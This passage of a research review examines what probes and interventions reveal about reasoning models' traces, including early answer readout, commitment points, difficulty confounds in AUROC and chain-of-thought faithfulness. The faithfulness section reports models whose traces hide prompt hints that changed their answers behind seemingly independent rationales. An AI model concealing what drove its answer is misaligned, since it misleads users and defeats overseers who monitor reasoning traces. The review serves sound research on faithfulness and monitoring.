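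Comparing models of different sizes helps a little, because the questions stay the same. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models distilled from R1. The probe for the full R1 became accurate quickly. For the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy stayed flat until late in the trace. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it started near chance and rose sharply in the second half. Average accuracy was 55.4% for the smallest model and 73.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

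This fits the recall explanation, since larger models store more facts. It fits the difficulty explanation equally well, because the same question is harder for a smaller model. The probes may also be partly responsible, since they failed at most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, possibly because training was unstable.

Four-option questions are easier for a probe because it only has to choose among four letters, and a model's first leaning will often match its final answer. As with forced answers, high early accuracy doesn't mean the later reasoning is useless, since that reasoning may correct the cases where the first leaning was wrong.

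Even when a probe is confident, the model may not have settled on an answer. On a question about Python syntax, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was correct for Python 2. At step 38, the fact that the question was about Python 3 came up in R1's trace, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

#### The option about to appear

A probe placed just before the model writes an option may detect that option rather than the final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this by training separate probes for the next option and the final answer at the same positions. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, solved synthetic logic puzzles with its reasoning mode off, so it wrote its reasoning as ordinary output. Just before the first wrong option appeared, the next-option probe identified that option 96.6% of the time, while the final-answer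 probe identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance.

On MMLU, by contrast, they predicted the final answer much better than the next option, using Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode and an attention probe over the whole prefix. Accuracy was 63 percentage points above the baseline for the final answer and 23 points above it for the next option. Even before the trace had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was 40 points above its baseline. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%.

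This supports Boppana and colleagues' finding that the answer is readable early on MMLU, and it makes copying from the text an unlikely explanation. The puzzles and MMLU differed in too many ways to tell what reversed the result. An attempt to reproduce the early readout on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 failed. A quarter of the way through the trace, the probe's accuracy was 29.4%, compared with 26.7% for always picking the most common letter. However, the probe read only 64 tokens at a time, so it may have missed the ones that mattered.

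How early a probe can predict the answer also depends on the task. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that chooses whether to act or abstain, and measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Through three-quarters of the trace, AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68, statistically no better than a prediction from the text alone. It reached 0.976 only at the end. A probe applied that late may be detecting what the trace has just stated, so its accuracy is not evidence that the decision existed earlier.

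### Backtracking and reconsideration

If a model's answer can be read from its activations at the start, phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" might not reflect real uncertainty. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label every step where the text showed backtracking, a sudden realisation or doubt about earlier reasoning. They called an R1 trace highly confident if the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability throughout. Of 522 MMLU traces, 215 met this standard.

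The highly confident traces had 0.020 such turns per step, and the others had 0.045. For GPT-OSS the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. Turns were about twice as common in the less confident traces, which suggests that many turns reflect real uncertainty. But the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts is too strong. Confident traces still had about half as many per step, and the comparison group included any trace in which confidence ever fell below 90%.

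The timing of the turns was inconclusive. Boppana and colleagues looked for changes of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading probability and checked the next ten steps for turns. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a change as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS showed a different pattern, and the results changed substantially with the window size and threshold. The probe can help identify traces with more uncertainty, but it does not show whether a particular "wait" caused a change of answer, followed one, or did neither.

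### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to locate the point where an answer becomes settled. They cut traces after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the probability of its most likely first token. The boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Every trace has a largest increase, so finding one does not show that the model committed at that point. An abrupt and lasting change is better evidence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence in all three models tested stayed above the midpoint between its no-trace and full-trace levels. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test of commitment, requiring the forced answer to remain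 correct at every later cut.

The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, across sets of mathematics, logic and science problems. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than difficulty. This conflicts less with *Reasoning Theater* than it seems to, because they discarded every trace whose problem the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and performative reasoning should be most common on those problems. They also required the full trace to raise confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, which favours traces with a large jump.

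They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. When they changed half the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 72% of runs if the changes came after the boundary, but in only 27% if the changes came before it and they removed the later text. The comparison is uneven because the removed text might have corrected the errors. The later changes altered the answer in the other 28% of runs, though perhaps only because they changed written copies of the answer.

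### Probes at intermediate answers

A model could stop earlier if it had a reliable signal that its current answer was correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for such a signal in six open-weight reasoning models. They split traces into segments at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract each intermediate answer and compare it with the known correct answer. A probe then used the activations at the last token of each segment to predict whether the segment's answer was correct. One token was enough here, probably because the model had just written the answer.

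AUROC was above 0.7 for most combinations of model and test set. It was above 0.9 for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME, but 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter model on logic problems. The probes were less reliable on kinds of problem they hadn't been trained on. For the same 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.82 on GSM8K but 0.56 on the logic problems, not far above chance. On AIME, that probe's predicted probabilities were off by 0.25 on average.

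The probes could also partly predict whether an answer would be correct before it appeared. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the text leading up to an answer and 79% at its peak. Always predicting "correct" would nearly match that peak, because about 77% of the intermediate answers were correct. AUROC is a better measure because the share of correct answers does not inflate it. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) objects that a good AUROC may still partly reflect which problems are hard, which the next section discusses.

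All three groups used their probes to stop traces early:

| Study | Model and test set | When to stop | Share of full accuracy kept | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | R1, MMLU | Probe 95% confident | 97% | 68% |
| Boppana and colleagues | R1, GPQA-Diamond | Probe 80% confident | 97% | 50% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH500 | Probe score above 0.85 | 99.5% | 24% |
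| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH500 | Probe score above 0.9 | 100% | 19% |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, MATH500 | One sentence labelled final | 89% | 39% |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, MATH500 | Five in a row labelled final | 98% | 26% |

Boppana and colleagues' abstract instead reports savings of 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. The large saving on MMLU is weak evidence that the probe stops skilfully, because answers forced at the start of reasoning were already accurate. A fair test would compare the probe with answering immediately. The two studies on mathematics saved about a quarter of the tokens with little loss, roughly in line with the careful stopping rules in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have information about correctness that they fail to use. The savings show that an outside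 program can use this information, but not that the model could use it without further training.

### Paths through the activations

Activations can also show whether a model processes hard problems differently or simply runs for longer. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, treated the activations at successive tokens as points on a path and measured how direct it was:

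directness = distance from first point to last / total length of path

Longer paths tend to be less direct. A path of 100 random steps has a directness of about 0.1, and one of 10,000 random steps has a directness of about 0.01. Since harder problems produce longer traces, their paths will look less direct even if nothing else about the processing changes.

To correct for this, Gjølbye and colleagues predicted each problem's directness from the logarithm of trace length, then correlated what was left over with difficulty. They estimated difficulty from the success rates of 32 models. These are the median correlations for six reasoning models and the conventional models they matched them with:

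| Problems | Reasoning models, corrected | Conventional models, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

In programming, the correlation for the reasoning models had been −0.73 before the correction, so its sign reversed. The corrected link was already visible in the first tenth of the trace. This is some evidence that reasoning models process harder programming problems differently, but it does not extend clearly to the other two fields. (Boolean satisfiability asks whether any assignment of true and false values meets a set of logical conditions.)

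The size of the effect also depends on the correction method. The gap between reasoning and conventional models on programming problems appeared under all four methods tried, but two of the alternatives gave directness results that disagreed with the main one. A more direct path is not necessarily better reasoning, and nobody has shown what causes the difference.

### How late in the layers a prediction settles

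Token counts weight every token equally, but some predictions form in later layers than others. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring effort by this depth. The method converts the activations at each layer into a probability distribution over the next token and compares it with the final layer's distribution. A token counts as deep-thinking if the two distributions first come close in roughly the last 15% of layers (layers 31 to 36 in GPT-OSS-120B). The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response.

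Across eight model configurations and four test sets, the ratio's average correlation with accuracy was 0.69, compared with −0.59 for token count. Each correlation comes from only five points, because the researchers sorted responses into five groups and averaged accuracy within each. They also pooled responses to different problems, so the ratio may partly indicate which problems were easy.

The ratio is a poor measure of effort for two reasons. First, every token passes through all the layers, so one that settles late takes no more computation than one that settles early. Second, the ratio doesn't account for length. In the paper's example, GPT-OSS-120B wrote a correct response of 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0% and a wrong one of 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9%, so the wrong response had a lower ratio but more deep-thinking tokens (about 3,900, compared with 700). Higher effort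 settings also lowered the ratio while improving accuracy, perhaps because the model spread the work over more tokens.

The ratio may still help to choose between attempts at one problem. On AIME 2025, the researchers ranked 48 attempts at each problem by the ratio over their first 50 tokens, kept the top half and took a majority vote. This gave 94.7% accuracy, against 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and used about half as many tokens. The accuracy gain is less than one of the 30 problems, so the token saving is the more convincing result. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that late settling marks too many tokens to be informative alone, and combines it with a measure of each token's relevance to the answer.

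Evidence that models use more of their depth on harder problems is mixed. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found no sign that later layers mattered more on harder MATH problems or on questions that chain several facts together. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found partly conflicting results using stories about family relationships, where the number of links sets the difficulty and the answer is a single token. The earlier paper averaged over every token in an answer, which could hide the use of extra depth at the few tokens that need it.

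## Comparing a partial trace with a fresh start and an attempt with its problem

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) compares partial traces with fresh starts, and attempts with other attempts at the same problem. These comparisons test simpler explanations for two results that may look like signs that the model has just made progress. A model may suddenly be able to finish a cut trace only because less work remains, and a probe may predict success early on only because it has detected an easy problem.

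### Giving a fresh start the same number of tokens

Researchers measure the value of a prefix by having the model continue from it several times and recording how often it succeeds. A sharp rise in this success rate between two prefixes looks like a breakthrough, an idea popularized by DeepSeek's account of "aha moments" in R1's training.

But suppose a problem always takes 3,000 tokens of routine calculation, and each continuation is limited to 1,000. Continuations that start before token 2,000 will all run out of tokens, and those that start there or later will all succeed. The success rate jumps from 0% to 100% at token 2,000, although nothing special happened there.

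The restart control gives a fresh attempt as many tokens as the prefix and its continuation have together:

advantage(t) = p(t, B) − R(t + B)

p(t, B) is the success rate when the model keeps the first t tokens of a trace and may write B more. R(t + B) is the success rate of fresh attempts limited to t + B tokens. In the example, both rates are 100% from token 2,000 onwards, so the advantage is zero.

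In a fresh attempt, the model also has to write the first t tokens, so the success rate is an average over all the ways it might begin, including attempts that finish before token t. The advantage is positive if this prefix is better than the model's typical start and negative if it is worse.

Bulut used 89 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty and two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, both compressed to 4-bit weights. This gave 178 problem-model pairs, each with one trace of up to 16,384 tokens. Bulut cut the traces at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and ran four continuations from each cut, with 1,024 tokens for reasoning and 512 for the answer. A breakthrough required a success rate of at least 75% at two cuts in a row.

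Bulut ran four fresh starts at each of four token budgets (1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192) and interpolated between the budgets. A pair counted as prefix-limited if the advantage was at least 50 percentage points and a fresh start with 4,096 tokens succeeded less than 75% of the time.

| Result | Ministral-3 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough within the first 16 tokens | 17 | 26 |
| Fresh start with 4,096 tokens is enough | 33 | 4 |
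| High success only at the last cut | 8 | 0 |
| Breakthrough without a large advantage | 2 | 3 |
| Prefix-limited | 0 | 1 |
| No reliable success | 29 | 55 |

Only one pair in 178 was prefix-limited. Its prefix was 896 tokens long and had an advantage of 75 points.

Bulut found one breakthrough among 178 pairs, but a later breakthrough could have appeared in at most 51 of them, because 84 had no reliable success to explain and 43 succeeded almost from the start. The definition of a breakthrough also affects the count. Two other pairs passed the 50-point margin, but Bulut classed them as budget-limited because a fresh start with 4,096 tokens was enough. With a 25-point margin, seven pairs would have passed rather than three. Rates from four attempts have standard errors of up to 25 points, so the experiment could easily miss a modest advantage.

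A separate check gives more direct evidence that small continuation budgets can create apparent breakthroughs. When Bulut raised the budget from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, Ministral-3 could start from 16-token prefixes and solve problems that had seemed to need a breakthrough in the middle of the trace.

### Compute-starved and capability-limited failure

The fresh starts also show why each model failed. In the largest batch of problems, excluding those with a breakthrough in the first 16 tokens, Ministral-3 solved 0% from scratch with 1,024 tokens, 19% with 2,048, 45% with 4,096 and 79% with 8,192. Bulut calls its failures compute-starved because more tokens fixed most of them. On the same problems, Gemma-4 stayed between 10% and 12% at every budget, so Bulut calls its failures capability-limited.

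Ministral-3's 0% is partly due to which problems Bulut left out, since a model that can solve a problem in 1,024 tokens will usually show a breakthrough at the first cut. That choice can't explain the later rise to 79%. The label "capability-limited" applies to Gemma-4 only for budgets up to 8,192 tokens, and a larger budget might have helped. On 18 of its 40 problems, the success rate fell at least once as the budget grew, though some of these falls are probably due to chance, since each budget had four attempts.

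A few fresh starts at different budgets would also help identify which kind of failure occurred in the earlier studies that capped traces at about 8,000 tokens.

### Whether a long prefix saves tokens or opens new solutions

Bulut examined 13 Ministral-3 traces that reached a high success rate only at the last cut. For nine of them, Bulut had tested a fresh start with a matching token budget, and continuing beat restarting every time, by a median of 31 points. The other four would have needed a fresh start with 9,216 tokens, which Bulut had not run. Compared with fresh starts at 8,192 tokens, continuing did better for two of the four and tied for the other two.

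With at most 8,192 tokens, fresh starts still succeeded at least 75% of the time on 11 of the 13 problems, and on nine they matched the success rate from the prefix. Bulut concludes that accumulated reasoning mostly acts as "compute compression", meaning that it lets the model reach the same success rate with fewer total tokens. A model could in principle write the same prefix again, so no solution is strictly out of reach of a fresh start, but for two of the 13 problems the experiment doesn't show how many tokens that would take.

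The saving also covers only generated tokens. Continuing from a stored prefix can reuse earlier computation, but attention requires more computation in a longer trace, and Bulut didn't measure either effect.

The nine wins are weaker evidence than they seem. Bulut chose these traces because at least six of eight continuations succeeded, then used the same continuations to calculate the advantage. This favours unusually good prefixes and partly lucky results.

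Atri and Luo (2026), in *Expanding LLM Reasoning*, show how large this kind of bias can be. They continued stored traces from many steps and picked the steps with the highest success rates. In five combinations of model and benchmark, those steps beat the average step by 14.25 points when they used the same continuations for choosing and scoring, and by 4.25 points when they used separate continuations for scoring.

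Atri and Luo also found some evidence that keeping a prefix saves tokens. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH500, they rewrote only the last part of each trace and reached 83.0% accuracy, about 5 points better than voting among fresh attempts with the same total number of generated tokens. The result for the only other model they could test this way was inconclusive.

Prefixes from failed attempts tend to be worse than a fresh start. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cut wrong answers at several points and had the model continue. In most cases, continuing from even the first 20% of the response succeeded substantially less often than starting fresh. The experiment did not match token budgets, and it used only wrong attempts, which made bad prefixes more likely, just as Bulut's choice of traces made good ones more likely.

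Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, cut failed Qwen3-4B traces on AIME 2026 at different points and generated new endings. The success rate was high for early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low for later ones. Later cuts left fewer tokens for the new ending, which may account for part of the drop. A longer prefix can also make success less likely, for example when the model makes a mistake and keeps building on it.

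*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) proves that a model that builds on its earlier attempts needs far fewer of them than independent sampling does, provided it reliably finds its earliest wrong step. The number of attempts then grows polynomially with the length of the solution, rather than exponentially. Bulut takes the savings in Ministral-3 as an example of what happens when a model can't reliably find that step. The theorem fits this case only loosely, because it concerns a model reflecting on past attempts, while Bulut's models simply continued a cut trace.

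#### Larger models and budgets

Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, compared long and repeated attempts on much larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used 57 olympiad proof problems and counted compute in blocks of 200,000 tokens, up to eight blocks per problem. In the simplest case, a model solves a problem in any new block with probability q, whatever it has written before. Its chance of success within K blocks is then

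s(K) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

If the first k blocks fail, the next one succeeds with probability q whether the model continues or restarts, so keeping the prefix gives no advantage. Results for the two GPT models followed this curve closely.

A prefix is more valuable if the model can find the right strategy in one block but needs more blocks to complete the proof, because after a restart the model would have to find the strategy again. To measure this, Hasan and colleagues gave the models a sketch of a correct strategy in at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 then finished the proof within one block in 162 of 171 attempts, so it had little to gain from a longer attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 improved more with further blocks. When predictions of how many of its 171 long attempts would succeed accounted for this improvement, their typical error fell from 7.2 to 2.9. Whether to continue an attempt therefore depends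 on the model, and Ministral-3's results don't reliably predict how much another model would gain.

### How a predictor can score well without reading the trace

Predictions of success can mislead in a similar way. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a MATH problem. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 after only four reasoning tokens, which David took as evidence that the model tracks its own progress.

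Four tokens contain very little progress for the probe to track. The model solved 85.1% of the 750 easy problems and 32.1% of the 750 hard ones, so a predictor that used only the easy and hard labels would score about 0.77. The probe still scored 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones, but problems within each group also differ in difficulty. Attempts could also fail by running too long, because David capped them at 512 tokens.

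AUROC compares successes with failures in pairs, counting a tied score as half, and the two attempts in a pair may come from the same problem or from different ones. If λ is the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same problem, then

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

Take two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10%, and 100 attempts at each. A predictor gives every attempt its problem's pass rate as a score, without looking at the attempt. Across both problems there are 100 successes and 100 failures, which make 10,000 pairs:

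| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 90 × 10 = 900 | 450 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 |

The total credit is 9,000, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each problem, every attempt has the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The predictor is very good at telling which problem is easier, but it can't tell which attempts at the same problem will fail.

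In this example λ is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of problems grows, and the pooled AUROC then depends almost entirely on comparisons between problems. With one attempt per problem, as in David's study, λ is zero, so even a high pooled AUROC cannot show by itself that the probe detected anything about the attempt.

Researchers can get around this by checking whether the probe improves on a question-only baseline, which predicts success from the problem alone, or by collecting many attempts at each problem and calculating AUROC within problems. The second method serves the same purpose for predictors as Wang's puzzle baselines did for trace length.

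### Difficulty in published data

Bulut tested how well difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt is correct, using 192,315 public R1 generations on 91,573 problems. Each attempt's score was the pass rate of the other attempts at the same problem, and 92% of problems had only one other attempt. Although this predictor used no reasoning traces, its AUROC was 0.873. On GPQA-Diamond, with 256 attempts per question from Llama-3.3-70B, the same method had an AUROC of 0.917.

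Published probes of internal states score 0.79 to 0.95, so difficulty could in principle account for most of these results. The comparison doesn't prove that it does, because Bulut's predictor used the outcomes of other attempts, which a probe doesn't have.

Bulut therefore built a probe like David's using 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to David's 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527). The within-problem AUROC stayed at chance at all ten points tested, up to token 512.

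This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the interval is narrow enough to rule out a useful average signal at four tokens for this type of probe. But the reconstruction did not match David's results later in the trace. David's AUROC stayed around 0.8 past 100 tokens, while Bulut's pooled figure fell to 0.586 by token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32. Bulut's explanation is that early activations still carry information from the question, which fades as the model writes. The results might also differ because of the models, the token cap or the choice of problems.

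Bulut also tested a question-only baseline on the two small models, using an analysis fixed in advance. The baseline predicted success from the problem's difficulty level, topic and simple text features, and from which model was answering. Its AUROC on 33 held-out runs was 0.83. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens, such as the model's uncertainty about each next token, raised this to 0.85. The confidence interval for the change was −0.054 to +0.167, so the test showed no clear gain but could not rule out a moderate one.

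### What is left within a problem

Bulut did find some information about the attempt when testing for it directly. When Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations and retrained the probe, the within-problem AUROC was still at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. Probes trained on one problem at a time did much better on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of those problems, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first. Bulut ran these checks after seeing the main results, and the three problems contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

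Two other groups found the same gap between pooled and within-problem results. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly five reasoning models favoured their most likely next token. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are language models that use software tools to work on a task over many turns.

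| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe after four tokens (Bulut) | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| Average certainty over the whole trace (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.799 | 0.583 |
| Failure rate for the task (Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| An agent's first ten turns (Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) | 0.722 | 0.599 |

Right and wrong attempts at the same problem tend to become easier to tell apart as they go on. For the same set of agent runs, AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Zhou and colleagues found that certainty early in a trace barely separated right from wrong attempts at the same question, but was more informative near the end. *ReasonOps* (2026) reports a within-problem AUROC of about 0.70 using the kinds of step in a complete trace, such as backtracking, compared with 0.55 using trace length.

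*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports higher figures, between 0.74 and 0.79, for confidence scores with difficulty held constant. It measured difficulty by how many of three other models solved the question, which gives only four levels. Questions at the same level can still differ in difficulty for the model under test, so recognising easier questions may account for part of these figures.

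This does not show how much of the performance of Zhang and colleagues' intermediate-answer probes comes from problem difficulty. Bulut predicts that their results would shrink substantially if they were compared with a question-only baseline and evaluated within problems. This prediction is less certain than the finding about early tokens, because the probes are used to classify answers already written, and a single trace can contain both right and wrong answers. Work on programs has begun to report within-problem results. For example, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) gives within-problem AUROC alongside the pooled value where the difference matters.

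A predictor that detects only difficulty can still help divide tokens between problems. Zhou and colleagues used certainty over the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many attempts each question should get, and certainty over the last 500 tokens to weight the votes. Compared with a majority vote among 256 attempts at every question, this method used 82% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%.

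Stopping an attempt that is going badly requires information about that attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated agents working through many tasks on a fixed token budget. In one set of coding tasks, stopping runs after five turns increased the number of tasks solved only if the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55.

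## Whether the written steps record the computation

Researchers often describe passages of a trace as checking, exploring or backtracking. These descriptions assume that the English meaning of the text matches what the network was doing when it generated it. Experiments on faithfulness, the match between a trace and the computation behind the answer, test at least three different things:

- Disclosure: whether the text names what actually caused the answer.
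- Causal effect: whether the answer would change if a written step were different.
- Useful computation: whether the tokens help the model reach the answer, regardless of their meaning.

A trace can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24 and adds that a professor believes the answer is 418. The model writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 78, and answers 418. Without the remark, it gets 17 × 4 right and answers 408. The trace fails the disclosure test because the model never mentions the remark that caused its mistake. The written steps still affect the answer, because if an experimenter changes 78 to 68, the model answers 408. A row of dots gives no information about the computation and contains no step to change, but the extra passes through the network may still help the model.

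*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens from reasoning text. Reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, and reasoning text is what a reader takes those tokens to mean. The tokens can carry that state well even if the reader's interpretation is wrong.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) matches three kinds of unfaithfulness to separate tests, and no single test detects all three. If a model writes a justification for an answer it has already reached, adding a hint to the prompt can expose this. If the text supports a computation other than the one it describes, altering or removing steps should show it. If the exact wording encodes hidden information, paraphrasing the trace should lower accuracy.

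### Hints and disclosure

In a hint experiment, researchers ask a question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the trace mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The features changed models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

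In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to MMLU and GPQA questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. Training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off.

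Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young judged disclosure in two ways. One method searched for keywords such as "professor" and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Here are six of the models:

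| Model | Disclosure, Claude as judge | Disclosure, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The measured rate of disclosure depends heavily on how it is judged. For hints that cited a professor, average disclosure was 97% by keyword search and 54% by Claude's judgement. A trace might mention the professor and then present the answer as an independent conclusion, which a keyword search would count as disclosure but a judge looking for dependence would not. The method also affects how models compare, with Qwen3.5-27B ranking first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

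R1's disclosure rate also rose from 39% in the earlier study to 75%. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge may have counted more responses as acknowledgements. The increase therefore does not show that R1 became more honest, and neither figure is a fixed property of the model. Even within Young's study, disclosure ranged from 36% for hints about the model's own earlier answer to 79% for hints that came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

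The disclosure rate has two further weaknesses. Young ran each condition once, so some answers may have switched to the suggested option for reasons unrelated to the hint, and in those cases there was no influence to disclose. The rate also covers only cases in which the answer changed, so a model would score 100% if all its traces included a statement that it relied on the hint, even if most of the hints had no effect on it.

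OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests that count both kinds of mistake. In some of them, a second model reads the trace and judges whether a change to the prompt, such as a hint, influenced the answer. The score depends on how often the second model is right, both when the change influenced the answer and when it didn't. Across all the tests, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. Most of the gap came from shorter traces, some of which were empty or nearly empty.

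On a test of health questions that included patients' opinions, Astra still scored lower than Sol when the two models' traces were equally long. The opinions shifted Astra's answers, but its traces contained a rationale that looked independent of them. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinions more often than Sol's did. Young found a different pattern in the open-weight models: hint-related keywords appeared in about 88% of traces but only 29% of final answers. Neither traces nor final answers reliably reveal more about what influenced a model, so a researcher should examine both.

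In the earlier study, Chen, Benton and colleagues found that traces that failed to disclose a hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it. Some of a model's tokens may therefore go into justifying an answer that the hint supplied. Young found no consistent relation between length and disclosure, but compared typical trace lengths across models, which cannot show whether a given model writes more when it omits a hint.

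### Changing or removing a step

A trace that omits a hint may still contain calculations that the answer depends on. The deletion test in an earlier section could not show whether the answer depends on them, because it left the later steps in place.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) avoids this with sentence resampling, in which the model writes the rest of the trace again. The experimenter cuts the trace just before a sentence, lets the model write a different sentence and continue to an answer, and repeats this many times. A second set of runs starts just after the original sentence. If 90% of the runs that keep the sentence reach a certain answer and 60% of the runs that replace it do, the sentence raised the chance of that answer by 30 percentage points.

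If the model usually replaces a sentence with the same idea in other words, even an essential sentence will seem to have no effect, so the replacement has to differ in meaning. A sentence can also seem unimportant because the model would have found another way to the same answer. A large effect shows that the sentence influenced the text after it, but not that the sentence describes how the network produced that text.

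Individual reasoning steps often have little effect on a model's answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, on open-weight reasoning models. Between 30% and 60% of the models' steps had minimal causal impact on their answers to mathematics questions, and removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy. The removal result is important because it changes many steps together, while a test of a single step can miss the importance of a result that the trace repeats elsewhere.

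A step that the answer doesn't need can still be a faithful record of what the model did. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, separate the two properties. They first map which earlier steps logically support each later one. They then measure how much information the earlier steps give the model for predicting each later step:

unfaithful share = information beyond what the supporting steps provide / total information

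inefficient share = information used in steps that do not lead to the answer / total information

When a model abandons a wrong approach and starts again, the abandoned part is inefficient but may be entirely faithful. A short, direct solution can be unfaithful if its steps depend on earlier text that does not logically support them. On mathematics problems and questions that combine several facts, neither the inefficient share nor the unfaithful share of the reasoning was consistently related to whether the answer was right, so accuracy cannot be used to estimate either.

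#### Timing of the answer in the text and the network

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the text with the network's activations at each step. They used nine open-weight models, some of them conventional, and seven test sets. They converted the activations into token probabilities, then checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3 and whether it had already appeared in the text. The two checks agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. The researchers classified 58% of the mismatches they detected as "confabulated steps", in which the text continues while the probability hardly changes.

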